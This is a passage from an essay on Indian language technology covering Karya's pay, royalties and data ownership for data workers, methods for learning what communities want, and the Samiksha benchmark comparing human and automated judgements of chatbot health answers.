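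Since then a few people have earned much more. Achat Wangsu, who checks data in Arunachal Pradesh and travelled between villages training others, had made $3,000 by the time of the 2025 report, so the cap evidently no longer applies to everyone. But average earnings have not risen. Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages by July 2026, which is at most $22 for each registered worker, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour. The average in 2023 was about $27. Many people may have registered and done no work, which would lower the average.

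Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by 25.8% on average in the 2025–26 financial year. The figure is based on what workers said they earned before, but 72% of them had no income of their own, so it is unclear how Karya calculated a percentage for them. The competition entry describes the 25.8% as a rise in household income rather than workers' own income. The entry puts average income before Karya at $156 a year. If that is the right baseline, the gain is about $40 a year.

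Karya's work may not go to the poorest people. When Karya first opened the app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It now relies on local charities to hand out access codes, and 58% of its workers are women. But the average worker has finished class 11 or 12, close to the end of secondary school, and the women profiled on Karya's website include a pharmacist and an electrical engineer. Both had good reasons to want work they could do at home, but a few thousand rupees would matter much more to beggars and subsistence farmers.

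### Women who worked in bathrooms and on roofs

Bali and her colleagues had hoped that phone work would suit women whose families did not want them to go out to a job. *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022), a study by a team that included Bali and Seshadri, looked at low-income Indian women who used a platform of this kind. The women struggled to get permission from their families and often had to hide the work. It harmed their physical and emotional health but gave them more confidence and independence.

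Bali told Stanford that a woman with a phone cannot necessarily work anywhere, because she may have no room to herself and no time until the housework is done. She said some women recorded in the bathroom, or on the roof at night while everyone slept. Many told their families nothing. Those who did tell them met reactions ranging from anger to teasing about having become earners.

They wanted to continue anyway, partly because the work gave them cash of their own and partly because it let them show that they were useful. One woman had heard since her schooldays that her dialect was lower-class, and being asked to record it convinced her that nothing was wrong with it.

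Bali rejects the excuse that technologists can ignore these problems because they are social. She suggests features that would let women keep the work private, as well as support groups and forums where they could discuss tasks and help each other. These ideas are sensible but could conflict, since messages from a forum might expose a woman who is hiding the work. They also don't give women more time.

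The Marathi study suggests another approach, which is to have a charity people already know introduce the project to a whole group. Most participants in Amale and Kolhapur were women, yet they worked openly and with others, perhaps because the project was introduced this way. Abraham and colleagues did not investigate family opposition, so this is only a possibility, but neighbours are probably less likely to mock an open activity they share than one woman's secret job.

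J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, tested Karya's app with women in and around Kolkata. Of these women, 69% had never worked for pay and only 36% had the final say over whether they took a job. Karya reports that three times as many accepted work when it was flexible and home-based. This shows demand for such work, but not whether the women could do it undisturbed.

### Royalties

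Wages pay people for their time, but a recording can be sold again after they have finished. In 2022 Bali was "thinking about" giving workers a stake in the data, with a royalty whenever someone bought it. She thought a platform could manage this, but a researcher collecting a small dataset could not. By 2024 she described the royalty arrangement as something Karya did.

It had already begun. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya promised workers all the revenue from each resale, divided according to the hours they had put in. Chopra said Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 people. That is about $29 each, slightly more than the average worker had earned in wages, but only about one in eight of Karya's workers received royalties. The reporter met none of the recipients.

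Karya has published little about royalties since. Its 2025 report gives totals for wages, workers and tasks but not for royalties, and its website gave no royalty total in July 2026. Economics researchers Gopikrishnan Annamalai and Kavya Sanjaya call the payments "thin" in Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*. They explain that companies prefer to buy data outright because one person's contribution is hard to trace once a developer has mixed it with other data and trained a model on it.

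Royalties are also likely to be small because Karya gives much of its data away. Its largest project was Vaani, which recorded people describing pictures in their own language, district by district. *VAANI* (2026) names Karya as one of three suppliers. Nearly 48,000 people worked on Karya's part, more than a third of everyone Karya had registered by January 2026. The Vaani data and the Marathi recordings from 2020 are now free for anyone to use, so there is presumably no resale revenue to share.

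When a dataset is released for free, a university or a small company can build something for Marathi speakers without paying for a licence, which is the kind of access Bali wants for neglected languages. But workers cannot then earn an income from selling the data, so their first payment has to be fair by itself.

Some contributors to public datasets are unpaid. Bhashini, the Indian government's language programme, has a campaign called Bhasha Daan, or "language donation", in which volunteers record, transcribe and translate sentences. Many people may be happy to do this, because Bali has found that pride in a language is a strong motive, especially in small communities. But unpaid work is less fair to someone who gives up a day's wages than to a student with a free evening, and companies can profit from both people's work.

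### Who decides what happens to the data

In its promotional material, Karya goes beyond promising royalties and says that workers "own their data". An owner can usually refuse to sell, but Karya describes no way for workers to turn down a buyer, set conditions or withdraw a recording. Karya sells the data and the workers receive the proceeds. TIME called this "de-facto ownership", but a claim on revenue would be more accurate.

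The difference would matter if, for example, a company wanted Kannada recordings for a system to monitor phone calls. With a royalty, the speakers would be paid for this use without being asked for their consent. Karya's managers might well refuse, as they did with content moderation, but the decision would be the managers', not the speakers'. Bali seems aware of the difference, since she mentioned data sovereignty, meaning people's authority over their own data, as a separate question when she raised royalties in 2022.

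Some of Karya's projects give workers influence over what goes into a dataset. In Sanmati, which the Gates Foundation funds, 20,000 low-income women helped define what counts as gender bias in six Indian languages. Their judgements now form the basis of a test for AI systems. The women had more influence than workers who only read out sentences that someone else wrote, but the project gives them no say over who uses the result.

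Tattle, a small Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse, has tried to go further. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed its work for eight months in 2024 for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). Tattle invited 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely. Tattle had chosen hate as the first subject, and the group chose sex-related crimes as the second. Tattle was also looking for a way to govern its datasets collectively, but it had not yet decided what rights contributors should keep or what its own role as custodian should be. Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle work on these questions, so she was a participant as well as an observer.

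Karya's 200,000 contributors are too many to reach a decision in an online workshop, as 23 people can. But the people who contributed to a single dataset could elect a few fellow contributors to approve its buyers.

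## Samiksha and the problem of finding out what people want

People who recorded a dataset could vote on a buyer because they would know which company it was and its stated use for the data. Deciding what to build is harder, since most of the options don't exist yet. Mukhija and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021. They start from the view that speakers know best what use a technology is to them, but add that people can only choose among things they know about. Someone who has never used voice search is unlikely to ask for it, and someone who has only heard of it may not realise how often it fails.

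Technologists also guess badly about what people want. Fortune (2024) reported an anecdote of Bali's in which some women looked disdainfully at a person who had apparently offered them a game. "Do you think we have time for playing games?" they asked.

Members of a community also disagree. Bali told Stanford about a chatbot that mixed languages, as many Indians do with their friends. Some users were delighted that it talked so naturally. Others disliked a machine trying to be human, or thought a chatbot should speak "properly". The developers would have learned very little from an average of these opinions. Her group considered having the chatbot start in one language, mix in a little of another and adjust to each user's response. This was difficult to implement, so they stuck to chatbots that used one language.

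### Putting a value on each feature

Mukhija and colleagues borrow their solution from economics, psychology and design research. Researchers first interview people about what they value. In one technique, laddering, they keep asking why a feature matters. A woman who likes voice messages might say they help her stay in touch, and that staying in touch makes her feel safe. Safety is what she values, and voice messages are one way to provide it. Researchers can also ask people to sort cards describing possible products, which shows how they think about the options.

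The researchers then describe several possible products by their features and price. People choose between them, and from many choices the researchers infer what each feature is worth to them. This is easier than asking people what they would pay for voice search. Most people have never put a price on such a thing, and they may name a sum they don't have. People tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, although these are simpler to ask.

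The paper's example compares a $100 spell checker, which works in the person's own low-resource language and needs a keyboard, with a $30 voice search, which works in English and needs a microphone. The spell checker costs more because data in the low-resource language is expensive to collect.

If most people choose the voice search, the researchers still won't know whether people prefer English, speaking, or saving $70. They have to vary the features separately, for instance by also offering voice search in the local language. They should also include the option of carrying on as before.

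The usual statistical model adds up the value of a product's features, subtracts its price and allows for some randomness. Suppose, using invented figures, that people's choices imply the local language is worth $70 to them and voice search is worth $25 more than spell checking. The local-language spell checker is then worth $30 less than its price, and the voice search $5 less, which gives the voice search a $25 lead. In the simplest model, the share of people choosing the voice search over the spell checker is 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is that lead in dollars and k measures how strongly people respond to a dollar. If k is 0.02, about 62% choose the voice search. At equal prices, the spell checker would lead by $45 and 71% would choose it.

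In this example, people seem to prefer English only because their own language costs more, and it costs more because nobody has collected the data. A developer who followed the survey would leave the language as neglected as before. This seems to me the main danger of using prices. A subsidy could reverse the survey's result.

Mukhija and colleagues admit several other weaknesses. One person's rating of seven may not mean the same as another's. People asked to rank a long list get tired and order the last few items at random. If the researchers leave out a feature that matters, such as whether a woman can use the product without being overheard, their estimates will be misleading. The simplest model also works poorly for products that are close substitutes, though more flexible models exist.

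The paper distinguishes between how much a technology satisfies people and how much it improves their lives. Willingness to pay measures only satisfaction, and it depends on people having money. The team suggests giving priority to the worst off when choosing between communities, but this does not help a woman whose husband controls the household's money. The technologists and their partners also decide which of the community's values to encourage, so that the product does not worsen existing inequalities. This is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves outsiders with considerable power.

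The team proposed these methods but did not test them. The Idu Mishmi asked for a dictionary without taking part in a choice experiment, and a conversation is probably enough for a small community with a clear request. Surveys would be more useful for a large, divided group such as Gondi speakers.

One of the paper's case studies supports asking users earlier, though not the full method. Developers built a tool that suggested translations to volunteers at Pratham Books, one sentence at a time. The volunteers wanted to work within the paragraphs of the story, and constant suggestions interrupted their thinking. The developers learned this only when they tested the finished tool with users, and they could probably have learned it sooner from a few interviews.

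None of this is new outside language technology. In 2022 a conference accepted a paper by Bali and her colleagues on six conundrums of using language technology for social good. Most of the conference's reviewers studied how people interact with computers, and Bali recalled that almost all of them asked whether language researchers really didn't already think about such things.

### When speakers want the larger language

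A survey of this kind may find that people want technology in the majority language. Mukhija and colleagues warn that speakers of a minority language may not want to be identified with it, or may want to use a bigger language because it offers better prospects. Pushing minority-language technology on them would be futile and "overreaching".

Bali made the same point in 2022, when she remarked on the burden of preserving a dialect. She is right about individuals, but their choices don't settle what a community wants. A father may choose an English app for his daughter because employers ask for English, and still hope that the local language survives. A choice experiment would record the first preference and miss the second, because no single purchase keeps a language alive. People also learn to look down on their own speech, as the woman in Karya's study had done until somebody paid her to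 record it. It is usually best to offer both languages, but a developer with money for only one product can't.

### Depending on other people's models

Even a community that agrees on what it wants may be unable to build it, because it cannot train a large model itself. Bali worried in 2022 that such a community might wait a hundred years for a richer organisation to help, and that its older tools might not work with everyone else's software. She did not think the builders of large models intended this, and hoped that discussing the problem would change what they did. She also wanted researchers to shrink the models so they could run on cheap devices.

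Since then, companies have released many large models for anyone to download, so using one no longer requires permission, but it still requires expensive hardware. The Samiksha health study used clusters of eight specialised processors, which few villages could afford.

People who depend on someone else's model at least need to know whether it works in their language. Bali told Stanford that developers had no test data for many of the languages they claimed their models covered, so they learned how badly a system worked only after releasing it. Samiksha is an attempt to find that out before release.

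### The health test

Samiksha, a Sanskrit word for careful analysis, is a way of building benchmarks from questions that ordinary users might ask. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) presented the first trial in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Bali is one of the paper's eight authors. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to help govern AI, came up with the community-centred design. Karya recruited the workers and collected the data, and Microsoft Research India advised on method.

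Between June and August 2025 the team interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health in India, four of which already ran chatbots. The representatives described what people ask, what a good answer looks like and what could go wrong. The researchers grouped their notes into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older people, plus a category for everything else.

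Karya then hired fifteen data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and paid them 10 rupees per question. They wrote 810 questions. The questions included whether papaya leaves help with dengue and how to control diabetes without taking the tablets. A woman who had had a Caesarean six years earlier wanted to know whether she could give birth normally next time.

The workers also translated and adapted 260 questions from the records of a working chatbot into each language. The team left these out of the evaluation because many made little sense without the rest of the conversation, but they were the only questions that real users had asked. Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that the invented questions were less urgent. Some also followed the researchers' examples. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

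The Indian model Sarvam-M, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered the 810 questions. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers for 20 rupees per task. The team does not report how long a task took, so the pay can't be compared with Karya's hourly rates. Workers marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

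Qwen3 did best on both measures and Llama worst. But none of the workers was judging as a medical expert, and the team wrote no reference answers to check against. The workers said they found accuracy hard to assess. The scores therefore show which answers people found clear and convincing, so a confident, well-written wrong answer could score highly.

### How far automated judges agreed with people

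Paying people to judge tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often ask another model to do it. Hamna and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, which both rated nearly everything highly. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Agreement was weakest on helpfulness. The workers penalised missing information and subtle errors that the automated judges overlooked.

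Scores bunched near the top tend to produce low correlations, so 0.13 may exaggerate the disagreement. Knowing how closely two workers agreed about the same answer would also help, but the study's main analysis doesn't include that figure.

A much larger round followed. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, report on 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, counting Indian English. They collected about 150,000 human assessments. Automated judges assessed 17 models and people assessed 14 of them. The most surprising result concerned OpenAI's GPT-5:

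| Judges | Task | Best model | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rate one answer | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Last of 14 |
| People | Choose between two | Gemma-3-27B | 2nd of 14 |
| Automated | Rate one answer | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |
| Automated | Choose between two | GPT-5 | 1st of 14 |

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and present it mainly as a conflict between people and machines. But people's ratings of individual answers also conflicted with their side-by-side comparisons, which came close to the automated ranking. One possible reason is that answers rated individually lost marks for each type of fault, and GPT-5's answers were long and full of jargon. A reader may notice these faults and still prefer the fuller answer to a thinner one.

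The absolute scores are just as hard to reconcile. People rated single answers 2.57 out of 3 on average, yet they said both answers were bad in 24% of comparisons, and in 39% of those in Tamil. The form of the question evidently affects the result a great deal, as Mukhija and colleagues would have predicted.

This also complicates the team's attempt to correct the automated judges. The overall correlation between human and automated rankings was 0.27. When the researchers showed Sarvam-M examples of human ratings, its agreement with people improved by 80% and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. But the examples came from the single ratings. Showing the judge people's side-by-side choices instead might not have lowered GPT-5's rank. This problem with the method matters more than GPT-5's exact place, since newer models have overtaken it.

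The larger round also asked workers whether an answer showed knowledge of their local context, and the models differed more on this than on anything else. Several answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, recommending that country's payment apps or citing its labour law. The models had no information about the user's location, so the mistake is partly excusable, but a test translated from English would probably not have revealed it.

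### Who decides what counts as a good answer

The research partners chose the subjects, languages and models. Civil-society groups suggested topics and standards, but researchers turned these into themes and scoring rules. Workers chose their own questions within the themes. Karya's coordinators sent back questions that seemed too general or too much like a textbook, and in the larger round, language experts could reject them. The workers had the most freedom when choosing between two answers, because nobody told them what counted as a good answer.

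The tests left out some of the organisations' advice. The organisations had said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, but the test allowed only one reply. They had also stressed sensitivity to people's families and culture, which was not among the four things workers scored in the health trial. The larger round added local knowledge, replaced accuracy with trust, and dropped most of the spoken explanations that workers had found tiring. The workers' complaints led to changes in the method, but the researchers decided what those changes would be.

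Civil-society groups are useful advisers because they hear from far more people than a research team could interview, but they are weaker as representatives. Each organisation nominated its own spokesperson, and most of those in the health trial had already committed themselves to chatbots. They also disagreed, with one preferring a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic and another wanting complete facts with references. The representatives said their views were no substitute for asking users. They received no pay for their time in either round, although Hamna and colleagues plan to introduce it.

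The fifteen question writers don't fill this gap. They were between 19 and 36, all but one had been to university, and all of them used chatbots regularly. Care of older people was one of the eight themes, but no older person wrote a question about it. The larger project involved more workers and held workshops with 11 experts. One expert, from Nagaland in the north-east, objected that the models recommended careers in digital technology when young people there generally hoped to train in beauty and spa work in a bigger city. Such local knowledge is valuable, but the workshops were held mainly in English, and participants mostly discussed English answers.

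Samiksha also starts later than Bali's own 4D process, which begins by asking people what they need. Samiksha starts with a chatbot and evaluates how good it is. One of the health organisations had built a chatbot that its workers ignored because they preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Scoring the quality of its answers would not have predicted this. The project also does not yet reach the communities with the least technology. Its 11 languages are all widely spoken and do not include Gondi or Idu Mishmi.

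### Caste and imported tests

At the India AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bali gave an example of what foreign developers miss. "As an Indian, race is not my primary social concern. Caste is," she said, according to Outlook Business. She argued that words such as "inclusion" and "safety" mean different things in different places, so a translated test may measure the wrong harm. An American test for racial bias would not detect a model that treats Black and white job applicants equally but discriminates against an Indian applicant whose surname suggests a low caste.

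Bali said that building AI for powerful regions and exporting it unchanged is a form of colonialism. But she also objected to treating this as a "Global South problem", since what developers build has to work for the whole world. She asked for universal protocols and benchmarks that work across cultures. These demands are compatible if the procedure is shared and the questions are local, which is how Samiksha's designers hope others will use it.

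It is not yet clear whether Samiksha can detect caste bias. Neither its themes nor its scoring rules mention caste, and the health study reports its workers' age, sex and education but not their caste. Workers could mark an answer down for ignoring local conditions, but those not disadvantaged by caste may not notice caste bias. In its Sanmati project, Karya asked low-income women what counted as gender bias. A similar project on caste would need to recruit Dalits and other people who face caste discrimination and let them write the questions and decide which answers are unacceptable.
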